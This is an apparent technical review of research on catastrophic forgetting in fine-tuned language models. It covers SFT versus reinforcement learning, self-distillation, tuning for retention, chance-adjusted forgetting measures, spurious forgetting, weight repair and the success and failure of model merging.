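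Their experiments fit the idea. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a three-billion-weight model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Forgetting depends on the training settings, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each achieved between learning the new skill and keeping older ones. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while leaving older ones almost unchanged, even without an explicit KL penalty. SFT caused more forgetting as performance on the new task improved, most sharply in mathematics.

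To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers ran a much smaller experiment. They trained a network to recognise both clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further only on whether a digit was odd or even. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many solutions were equally good. The KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

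The digit task was simple enough that Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels lay closest to the network's original predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. So the benefit came from the predictions the model ended up with, and on-policy training was one way to reach them.

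Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with one billion to eight billion weights. They trained each model on one of three tasks: IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured the average loss on the other two, a set of harder mathematics problems and two safety tests. The SFT answers came from a larger Llama model, and the reinforcement learning algorithm was GRPO. Their results for the larger models, in percentage points, were:

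| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means performance improved slightly. GRPO differs from SFT in several ways besides its use of on-policy data, so Chen and colleagues removed those other features one at a time. Models trained without the KL penalty still forgot little in most settings. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, learned less but forgot about as little. That left on-policy data as the main cause of the low forgetting.

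Chen and colleagues used bell curves to simulate how on-policy reinforcement learning and SFT affect old knowledge. When the model had two curves, one standing for old knowledge and one free to move, the on-policy method shifted the free curve and left the other alone. When the model was a single curve, the on-policy method lost more old knowledge than the SFT equivalent. That matches the textbook expectation, because reinforcement learning minimises KL in the direction that tends to make a model concentrate on one kind of answer and abandon others. Even with two curves, the on-policy method began to forget when the new target was far away, so the protection may weaken for a task very unlike anything the model already does.

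Chen and colleagues also trained models by SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model, and these models still forgot badly. When they sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting mostly disappeared. The first result fits poorly with the theory in *RL's Razor*, which implies that the starting model's own correct answers are the safest targets. Perhaps repeated training on a small fixed sample of five answers per question moved the models far from the distribution the sample came from.

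KL also predicted forgetting less well in these experiments. The correlation was 0.52, so KL explained about 27% of the variation. Llama 1B, for instance, lost more after training on its own MMLU answers than on the larger model's, even though training on its own answers produced a smaller KL divergence. Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples, which may partly explain the weaker correlation.

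### Self-distillation from example answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and the law firm has no program that can tell a good clause from a bad one. It has only examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this situation. It uses one model in two roles. The student gets only the question x. The teacher gets the question and an example answer c, with an instruction to write its own response. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's:

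loss = KL(π_student(y | x) ‖ π_teacher(y | x, c)).

In practice, training used the opposite direction of KL, which worked better. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, because a fixed teacher fell behind and an exact copy of the student made training unstable.

The method depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On a tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems by itself and all of them when shown an example answer. With the example, its outputs had a KL divergence of 0.68 from its normal behaviour, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT. The model with the example, which acts as the teacher, was therefore accurate and still fairly close to the original.

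Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medical questions in turn. Under SFT, performance on each skill fell once training moved to the next. Under SDFT, the model kept the earlier skills and its general abilities. SDFT also worked better on examples that omit the reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 31.2% on the medical questions before fine-tuning. SFT on bare answers shortened its responses and lowered the score to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%.

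SDFT used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a model with three billion weights, which was too weak to learn much from examples in its prompt. It also struggled to make large changes, such as teaching step-by-step reasoning to a model that had not done it before. *iSDFT* (2026) describes ordinary SDFT as a "maximum-plasticity choice" because SDFT trains the student to match the teacher fully, when a partial match might preserve more.

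### Gentler settings for ordinary fine-tuning

For each method, Shenfeld and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the best score on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that this choice causes much of the forgetting blamed on SFT. They repeated the tool-use experiment with the same model and data. SFT with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64 (the number of examples used for each update) scored 67.35% on tool use, but the average over six older abilities fell from 64.97% to 54.26%. When they lowered the learning rate to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size to 16, the tool-use score was 1.03 points lower than in the first run, and the average over the older abilities was 9.27 points higher.

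The 1.03 points lost on the tool-use test amount to only one of its 97 questions, and scores varied by about that much between runs. The harsher settings had cut the model's instruction-following score from 73% to 40%, which anyone looking only at the tool-use score would have missed.

Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern when they reran four of the comparisons in *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the others, in points:

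| Model and new task | SFT, harsher settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Gentler SFT removed most of the loss in every row. GRPO, an on-policy method, still preserved more in the smaller model.

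It is unclear which learning rate Chen and colleagues used for the 8B model. Their paper gives 5 × 10⁻⁶, but their released training script uses a harsher 5 × 10⁻⁵, which Joshi and colleagues adopted for their rerun. The rerun lost about as much on MMLU as the original, which suggests that the original also used the script's rate.

Joshi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry and then on tool use. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32 for both tasks, the SFT model reached 64.26% on tool use but lost much of its chemistry ability, as in the original SDFT experiment. They then changed only the tool-use settings, lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size to 16. With these settings, the SFT model learned both tasks and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as the SDFT model did.

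To choose the settings, they propose adding gain and retention:

U = (change in new-task accuracy) + (change in average accuracy on old abilities).

In the single-task tool-use experiment, the harsher SFT run gained 26.11 points and lost 10.71, for a net score of 15.40. The gentler run gained 25.08 and lost 1.43, for a net score of 23.65, so it ranks higher under the rule. SDFT scored 25.53.

When Joshi and colleagues applied the rule to a full range of settings and measured nine old abilities, SFT came within a point of SDFT on both chemistry and tool use. SDFT did clearly better on questions from the American bar exam, gaining 26.7 points there and losing 5.4 elsewhere, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Of these tasks, the bar exam is the closest to the law firm's, although drafting contracts is still quite different from answering exam questions. SDFT also needed the rule. Choosing its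 settings by bar exam score alone gained another 0.1 points on the exam but lost another 3.1 elsewhere.

The rule gives equal weight to the new task and to the average of nine abilities. A nine-point loss in one ability therefore counts the same as a one-point loss on the new task, and a gain in another ability can offset it. After SFT on chemistry, the run the rule selected had lost only 1.4 points on average, but its instruction-following score had fallen by nine, partly offset by a gain of almost six in writing code. A developer who cares about a particular ability, especially a safety behaviour, should set a separate limit on how far it can fall.

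Most of the damage appeared when models had to write free-form answers. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 on tests with fixed answer options. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting in the Verilog experiment only on multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether replay protected free-form writing equally well.

### What the two sides agree on

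Both sides find that SFT can cause severe forgetting, that the severity varies greatly between runs with similar gains, and that on-policy methods usually forget less when the settings are poor. Joshi and colleagues found that SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT before the damage became severe, which is an advantage for a firm that can't test everything its model used to do.

Joshi and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues about whether on-policy data is the reason a model can learn without forgetting. Chen and colleagues reported that, at a lower learning rate, SFT failed to reach the same score on the new task even with more passes through the data. The two results may be compatible. Chen and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth and trained for at most five times as many steps. If the steps needed rise in inverse proportion to the rate, as Marek and colleagues found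 in small models, that was at most half the training required. In the MMLU reruns, Joshi and colleagues cut the rate to a fifth, and their smaller batches gave eight times as many updates. No one has tested this directly by repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment with ten times the steps.

The gentler settings also fit the main finding of *RL's Razor*, that a model forgets less when it stays close to its base. A low learning rate could be another way to keep it close. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that a developer could check during training without testing old abilities, but neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task separated the good runs from the bad ones. They don't report trying the KL divergence on the new task, which Shenfeld and colleagues found most predictive of forgetting.

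Until such a sign exists, someone has to test the old abilities, but this can take fairly little computation. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as all nine tests. A simple search using 4 training runs instead of 21 found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.7 points of the best total on the bar exam.

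### Ten rounds, or fifty

These experiments cover short sequences of tasks. Joshi and colleagues' main experiment had two tasks, and they extended it to a third, the bar exam, without catastrophic forgetting. The SDFT sequence also had three. Marek and colleagues' had four, but in a tiny model doing arithmetic and sorting digits. People who never communicate with each other could put a popular open-weight model through many more rounds than that.

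Small losses might add up over many rounds. The model lost 1.43 points in the gentler tool-use run. At that rate, it would lose about 14 points after ten rounds and about 71 after fifty, which is more than its original average of 65. The rate must eventually slow, but the total loss could level off at three points or at forty, and a sequence of two or three tasks is too short to show which. It also doesn't test for plasticity loss, which Marek and colleagues name as a possible problem when a model learns many tasks.

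The usual way of measuring retention could hide a gradual decline, because the rule of gain plus retention compares a model only with the base it started from in that round. The start-up would compare its tool with Wren-Duo, so the result would not include any coding ability already lost between Wren-Instruct and Wren-Duo. Each developer in a long chain could approve a drop of one or two points without knowing how many others had done the same.

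Replay has a similar weakness when each developer generates the text from the latest model, because training on that text preserves whatever errors the model has picked up. Developers can counter this by merging the model with an earlier checkpoint or by always generating the replay text from Wren-Instruct. But text from Wren-Instruct would do little to protect what Wren's descendants learned later, such as contract law, so each new skill would need its own replay text.

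## Whether forgotten abilities are erased or only harder to reach

Suppose Wren-Instruct solves 70% of the problems on a programming test and Wren-Contracts solves 60%. Training on contracts may have erased part of what Wren knew about code, or Wren-Contracts may know as much as before and fail to show it, perhaps because it now treats every request as a request for a clause. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a score taken at one moment can't distinguish these cases. The law firm could recover a hidden ability with a better prompt or a little retraining, but it would have to teach an erased one again. The capacity argument also depends on which of these happened, because a full model has to erase something old to store something new.

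### Counting answers one by one

A drop in a model's overall score can understate how much it has forgotten, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models' answers to each question before and after training. They argue that a model that forgets one US president's name has still lost knowledge, even if it learns another's.

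Suppose Wren takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. It gets 80 right before a round of fine-tuning and 75 right afterward. Of its individual answers, 15 change from right to wrong and 10 change from wrong to right. The raw forgetting is 0.15, three times the net fall of 0.05, and the raw gain, which Harmon and colleagues call backward transfer, is 0.10.

Some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. With four options, a guess is wrong three times as often as it is right, so Wren's 20 wrong answers before fine-tuning imply about 6.7 lucky ones. They multiply this share by the share of wrong answers after training to estimate how much forgetting luck would produce:

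F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after) = (0.20/3) × 0.25 ≈ 0.017,

where a is the share of correct answers. Subtracting this from 0.15 leaves an adjusted forgetting of about 0.133. Wren probably knew about 73 of its 80 correct answers, so it lost roughly 18% of what it knew. The same correction reduces the gain from 0.10 to about 0.083.

This correction is probably too small. It assumes that a lucky guess turns into a wrong answer 25% of the time, the error rate for the whole test. But if Wren is still guessing on those questions, it will be wrong 75% of the time. About 5 of the 6.7 lucky answers would then become wrong by chance, and the adjusted forgetting would be 0.10.

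By the same reasoning, a model can appear to forget when its knowledge hasn't changed. If Wren scored 80 both times and guessed afresh on every question it didn't know, 5 answers would go from right to wrong, but the formula would subtract only 1.3 of them. Real models may repeat their guesses, which would make the error smaller. INTELLECT-2, which Harmon and colleagues suspect barely differs from its starting point, had an adjusted forgetting of 1.3 points. Figures of two or three points are therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten anything.

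### Where the losses fall

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public tests that they sorted into categories. The table gives some of their results in percentage points, adjusted for chance. The last column shows gains in mathematics and the others show forgetting.

| Model after training | All categories | Culture | Knowledge | Mathematics | Mathematics gained |
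|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (more pretraining, on code) | 7.6 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (instruction tuning) | 8.2 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 4.2 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (instruction tuning) | 10.8 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning, from a base model) | 5.4 | 15.7 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning, on little data) | 3.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 9.4 |
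| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B (reasoning, on much data) | 17.7 | 21.8 | 11.9 | 16.6 | 10.4 |

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Losses were higher in culture and knowledge, while mathematics and logic showed large gains. Larger models generally forgot less. Instruction tuning made Qwen2.5 lose 8.5 points at three billion weights and 6.7 at 32 billion. Harmon and colleagues conclude that widely used training methods cause far less forgetting than earlier research on sequential training suggests. This finding supports the case for careful training, although developers tend to publish the runs that went well.

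The category names are broader than the tests. "Culture" consists of two tests, one on sports and one on recommending films, and "knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Harmon and colleagues also think that many of the gains came from making better use of existing knowledge. A pretrained model often needs a carefully written prompt to show what it knows, while an instruction-tuned model can answer a plain question. If training can make knowledge easier to reach in this way, it can presumably also make it harder to reach.

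### When a model answers the wrong task

Harmon and colleagues found several cases of this when they looked at individual answers. Coding models given a plain chat-style prompt seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Asked who was president of the United States, such a model might respond and then continue into computer code, often with further answers inside it, so the scoring program could not tell which answer to mark. Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples before the question, removed much of this apparent forgetting. The Nemotron models sometimes gave a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside Python code.

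Harmon and colleagues summarize *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) as arguing that fine-tuning distorts how a model identifies the task in a prompt but does not erase its ability to do the task. If so, Wren-Contracts might treat a request for a Python function as a request to draft something, and a prompt that makes the task unmistakable could restore its programming ability. Harmon and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Jiang and colleagues attributed most of the decline over a series of fine-tuning tasks to a weaker ability to follow instructions.

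Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where a model does worse on an old task but still has the knowledge it needs. Using a synthetic dataset, they found that the first steps of training on a new task can disrupt "task alignment", the model's readiness to apply its knowledge to an old task. Freezing the model's lower layers during training reduced the losses in four settings. This fits their explanation, but freezing layers also limits how much the model can change, so it could protect stored knowledge too.

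*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that the disruption occurs in the first few tokens of an answer. If Wren-Contracts begins its response to a programming question with "Whereas", it will most likely go on to write a contract, however much it knows about Python. If this is right, a developer could restore the old behaviour by retraining only the layers nearest the output.

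### Answers that come and go during training

A model can also lose and regain the same answer within a single training run. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems, using either SFT or reinforcement learning, and saved eight checkpoints from each run. They counted the questions that an earlier checkpoint answered correctly but the last one got wrong. These made up 6.4% to 56.1% of all questions, depending on the model and the test. Many answers switched between right and wrong several times.

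The highest figures come from GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, and Li and colleagues did not correct them for chance. A model that guessed at random at all eight checkpoints would get about 65% of the questions right at one or more of the first seven checkpoints and wrong at the last (0.75 × (1 − 0.75⁷)). The 56.1% figure came from a model whose final score was 25.3%, almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing, so it is weak evidence of lost knowledge.

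After reinforcement learning, the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model solved 73.8% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500, but 89.6% had been solved by at least one checkpoint. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this gap, because the problems have no answer options. Random sampling wasn't responsible either, because Li and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token. Perhaps on many of these problems, small changes to the model's weights were enough to switch it back and forth between a right and a wrong solution.

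To recover the lost answers, Li and colleagues divided the attempts at each problem among the eight checkpoints. With 64 attempts per problem on a 2024 mathematics competition, the share of problems with at least one correct answer was 19 percentage points higher for the eight checkpoints together than for the final checkpoint alone. Earlier checkpoints could therefore solve problems that the final one usually missed, but this does not show that the final one had kept the solutions. A better sign of hidden ability is that the final checkpoint solved 22.5% of the problems when it had 64 attempts at each. The eight checkpoints together reached the same level with only 5 attempts, so some solutions had become less likely without disappearing.

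### Repairing the weights after training

Other researchers have recovered lost abilities by undoing part of the change to the weights. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, give each entry of the task vector a score:

S = |ΔW| − avg|W| · |ΔW|/|W|,

where W is the base weight and ΔW is the change. They keep the changes with the highest scores and return the other weights to their base values. The score favours large changes, which the new task probably needs, but penalizes changes that are large compared with the original weight, which Huang and colleagues associate with forgetting. Suppose the average weight has a size of 0.02 and fine-tuning moves two weights by 0.002 each. A weight of 0.05 gets a score of 0.0012, so its change is more likely to survive than that of a weight of 0.005, which gets −0.006.

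In one experiment, Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Its RTE accuracy rose from 0.819 to 0.890, but its average on four general tests fell from 0.62 to 0.14, and it could no longer solve any programming problems. Pruning restored the general average to 0.62, brought the programming score slightly above the original, and raised RTE accuracy to 0.897. Pruning also worked after a second round of fine-tuning. Training on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, lowered RTE accuracy from 0.890 to 0.652, and pruning raised it to 0.878 with almost no loss on WikiQA.

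In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) split each weight matrix's task vector into patterns that run through the whole matrix and rank them by strength. In a matrix of pure noise, these strengths would stay below a predictable limit. The method keeps only the patterns clearly stronger than noise and adds them to the base weights. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median strength. In one layer of a Llama model, 30 of 3,072 patterns passed.

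Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and measured nine other abilities. Their most extreme case was Qwen3.5-4B, trained on medical exam questions:

| Qwen3.5-4B | Medical questions | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.1% | 93.0% | 53.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 75.3% | 1.1% | 26.4% |
| Spectral repair | 75.5% | 81.6% | 60.0% |
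| Half-and-half average with the base | 75.4% | 85.9% | 59.2% |
| Forgetting-aware pruning | 60.9% | 92.8% | 49.8% |

Plain averaging restored more of the school mathematics than the spectral method. Across all 14 runs, however, the spectral method repaired 81% of the damage, compared with 76% for averaging. It also kept 73% of the improvements that fine-tuning had made on other tests, while averaging kept 56%. Each combination of model and task had only one training run.

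Forgetting-aware pruning restored the most school mathematics in this case but removed all the model's gains in medicine. Huang and colleagues found no such loss when they trained Llama3-8B on the same medical dataset. The models and training settings differed, and it is unclear which difference mattered. A developer should therefore test the new skill as well as the old ones after any repair.

All these repairs put information from the base model back into the damaged one, so their success doesn't show whether the damaged weights still held the old abilities. Returning every weight to its base value would restore all the old abilities, even if fine-tuning had erased them. The successful repairs do show that the model could have its new skill without most of the damage, which supports the case for careful training.

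After medical training and before repair, Qwen3.5-4B still solved about a quarter of the MATH-500 problems, which are generally harder than those in GSM8K. A model that had lost nearly all its school mathematics could hardly do that, so most of the collapse on GSM8K probably came from how the model responded to that particular test. Its score on MATH-500 fell too, which suggests that its mathematical ability had also declined in other ways.

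### Losses that a bad prompt does not explain

Other results are harder to attribute to a misread prompt. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 21 points lower in knowledge and 25 lower in culture, but 19 higher in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues asked for answers in a fixed multiple-choice format and gave the base model worked examples to teach it that format. If the tuned model had stopped following the format, its mathematics score should have fallen too. The tuned model may have lost facts or changed how it responds to certain questions, for example by declining to recommend a film.

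Better prompts did not remove all the forgetting in the coding models either. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's 7.6-point loss in the first table was measured with worked examples in the prompt. Some of that loss is probably chance, because the correction is weak, but it is well above the 1.3 points for INTELLECT-2.

The best evidence for real erasure is still the small, heavily trained model that got worse at English each time it got better at Spanish. Marek and colleagues measured how well it predicted the next words in English passages. The model could hardly have mistaken which language to predict, so overwriting is a more natural explanation. But we can infer little from this result about models with spare capacity.

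### What each recovery test can prove

Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so if an old fact comes back and the prompt didn't supply it, the fact must still have been in the model. Recovering a skill this way is weaker evidence, since worked examples may teach part of it. Researchers can check by giving the same prompt to a similar model that never had the skill. Examples can also distort tests of truthfulness or safety by showing the model how to behave, so Harmon and colleagues suggest using examples that demonstrate only the answer format.

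When few-shot prompting fails, the ability may still be there, because another prompt might work and nobody can try them all. Abro and Tahir put eight worked examples in their GSM8K prompt, and the medical model still scored 1.1%. It did much better on MATH-500, where they gave it no examples.

Retraining can recover abilities that prompts do not. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that brief training on a few old examples can undo spurious forgetting. Researchers should test the model on material left out of the retraining. Suppose a model has forgotten the capitals of sixty countries. If retraining on ten of them brings back the other fifty, those fifty must have survived in the weights, because nothing about the ten implies them. Quick recovery of long division would be weaker evidence that the skill had survived, since the model could rebuild it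 from other arithmetic it still knows.

Slow relearning is ambiguous too, because either the old ability is gone or the model may have lost plasticity, so a researcher also needs to test for plasticity loss. Retraining only the output layers gives a more specific result, because the lower layers stay as fine-tuning left them. If the ability returns, those layers must still compute much of what it needs.

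Partly reversing the weight change is most informative when the reversal is small. If undoing 5% of the change restored Wren's programming ability, most of that ability was probably intact, whereas undoing 90% might just copy it back from the base model. Failure proves little with this method too. Harmon and colleagues mixed three fine-tuned models with the checkpoints they came from, and only one improved, and only slightly. After the mixing, another model, OpenThinker3-7B, often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer. That can't show that the knowledge was missing, because the original checkpoint had never lost it. Averaging may have moved the weights into a region of high loss between the two models.

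Invented facts would allow a cleaner experiment, since a model could not have learned them anywhere else. A researcher could teach Wren a thousand unrelated invented facts, fine-tune it on contracts until it no longer recalled them, retrain it on five hundred of them, and test it on the other five hundred. A second copy of Wren would skip the first step but get the same fine-tuning and retraining, to show how many answers a model could guess. If Wren did much better on the test than this copy, the fine-tuning on contracts had not erased all the facts. If it did no better, the facts might be gone, or recovering them might take a different method.

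## When a single merge works and when it fails

Wren-Duo, the merge of the contracts model and the Spanish model, had no further training after the merge, so if it can't do something that one of those models could, the merge caused the loss. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they compare merged models with different baselines.

Suppose Wren-Instruct scores 50 on a contracts test and 50 on a Spanish test, and each specialist scores 80 on its own subject and 50 on the other. A merge that scores 70 on both tests beats the base model by 20 points on each. Its average is also higher than each specialist's average of 65, but it scores 10 points below each specialist on that specialist's own subject. A paper could fairly call this merge a success or a failure, depending on the comparison.

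### Merges that beat their parents

*Model soups* (2022) averaged models fine-tuned on the same task, so the merge had few differences to reconcile. Wren-Duo is a harder case because each parent has a skill the other lacks.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) tested merges of this harder kind. Three LoRA adapters were trained on the same Qwen2.5 base, one on list puzzles, one on string puzzles and one on arithmetic, and a program marked the answers. With a base of half a billion weights, the merged model answered 65% of all the questions correctly, against 59% for the best specialist. With seven billion weights, the figures were 87% and 81%. SmolLM2, a base model from another developer, gave a similar result, 66% against 61%.

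The best specialist had trained on only one of the three kinds of question, so these results show that the merged model was better overall, but not that it kept each specialist's full skill. For the smallest model, only the TIES merge was clearly ahead. Plain averaging was ahead in four of five training runs, which could be luck.

On harder puzzles, the averaged seven-billion-weight model scored 41%, the same as the best specialist. Routing, which keeps the adapters separate and sends each question to the specialist trained for it, scored 50%. Gilestro attributes the gap to dilution. When only one of three parents has learned something, averaging keeps a third of that parent's change to the weights. Dilution didn't lower the larger model's score on the easy puzzles, because its base model already had much of the skill they required. However, routing requires storing every adapter and deciding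 which one each question needs, and some questions, such as one about a Spanish lease, need both of Wren's specialists at once.

People who merge published models seldom get such neatly separated skills. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models, some with overlapping or conflicting aims. The study merged random selections of two to twelve versions with six methods and ran 16 standard tests. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, generally by less than 1% on average.

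TIES stayed close to the base, but the settings made this likely. Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of the changes in each task vector, then scaled the combined change to a tenth of its size. Their tests measured general ability, so a merge could score well even after losing much of what made each specialist useful.

### Merges that collapse

Cao and colleagues used the stricter comparison. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 300 million to 14 billion weights, on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether two questions mean the same thing. For each base, they merged all eight specialists into one model and compared it with each specialist on that specialist's own task:

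merging loss = (merged model's score / specialist's score − 1) × 100%.

The table gives the average loss over the eight tasks, in percent, without the minus signs.

| Base model | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.3 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 57.0 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 31.7 | 66.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.7 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 27.1 | 13.1 |
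| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4 | 17.0 | 26.1 | 62.6 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19.0 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 31.9 | 18.9 |
| T5-Base | 29.0 | 29.5 | 31.6 | 44.5 | 27.7 |
| T5-Large | 26.3 | 34.4 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| T5-XL | 20.0 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 21.2 | 25.7 |

Every method lost at least 13% on every base. Cao and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks matters far more than the choice of method. In their statistical test, differences between tasks were far too large to be chance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶), while differences between methods were not significant (p = 0.575). The second result is less conclusive because the test compared methods without first allowing for the huge differences between tasks, which could easily hide an effect. The method can clearly matter, since the table shows that DARE did much worse than the other methods on the Llama models.

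They also drew 64 LoRA adapters at random from a public collection built on Mistral-7B and formed 25 groups of eight from them. In two-thirds of the groups, merging reduced performance on at least one task by more than 30%. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original models on every task.

These figures describe the worst task in each group. In one group, one task lost 78% under plain averaging, but the other seven lost less than 4% on average, and one of those seven improved by 17%. The groups also overlap, because filling 25 groups of eight from 64 adapters uses each adapter about three times, so one incompatible adapter could cause poor results in several groups.

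### How much rests on one small test

The GLUE averages depend heavily on WNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another when the second replaces a pronoun with a name. Leaving out WNLI reduces the mean loss caused by plain averaging from 13.7% to 8.8% in the 3B Qwen model, from 17.4% to 9.2% in the 7B model, and from 19.0% to 9.6% in the 14B model.

The WNLI scores that Cao and colleagues report for the Qwen models are all consistent with a test of 71 questions. On such a test, the 14B specialist's 84.5% would be 60 correct answers, and the merged model's 12.7% would be 9. The drop is much too large to be bad luck. Ignorance alone doesn't explain it either, because WNLI has two possible answers and a model that guessed would get about 35 right.

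A model that gets 62 of 71 such questions wrong may understand them but give its answers backwards. The standard GLUE files use 1 for "follows" in WNLI but 0 in two other tasks, RTE and QNLI. If the specialists learned to answer with these numbers, the merged model may have applied the other tasks' code to WNLI. Reversing its answers would then give it 62 correct, two more than the specialist. The merged model may instead have written answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

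Other scores suggest similar failures. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the 7B merge scored 63.2% with each of the five methods. About 63% of the QQP pairs differ in meaning, so a model that always answered "different" would get this score. The merging loss is only 28%, even though a model that always gives the same answer has stopped distinguishing the pairs. After the DARE merge, the 7B model scored 0% on two tests that each have two possible answers, most likely because its output was consistently unreadable.

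These merged models would be useless to someone who needed the answers, but the scores don't show that merging erased the skills. A prompt with a few worked examples might recover some of those skills, as it did for the coding models that answered general questions with Python. Cao and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Differences inside the models

Cao and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which specialists would merge badly. They gave every specialist the same 40 inputs, five from each task, and measured how far apart the models' hidden states were in the last layer. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next while processing text.

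Across the 28 possible pairs of Qwen2.5 3B specialists, pairs whose hidden states were further apart lost significantly more performance when merged, with every method except DARE. Four measures of conflict between the task vectors, including how often their weight changes had opposite signs, were not significantly related to the performance lost. With only 28 pairs, a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

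When Cao and colleagues merged all eight specialists, a score based on these distances also predicted which tasks would degrade most. This result is weaker because one task, WNLI, had both the most unusual hidden states and the largest loss, and it accounts for about 70% of the covariance between the score and the loss.

Better evidence comes from one of the LoRA groups, where replacing the most incompatible adapter with one whose hidden states were closer to the others' reduced the worst loss under TIES from 70.8% to 17.8%. A second replacement gave 19.1%. Some improvement was likely because the swap removed the task that had failed, but the replacements could have failed too.

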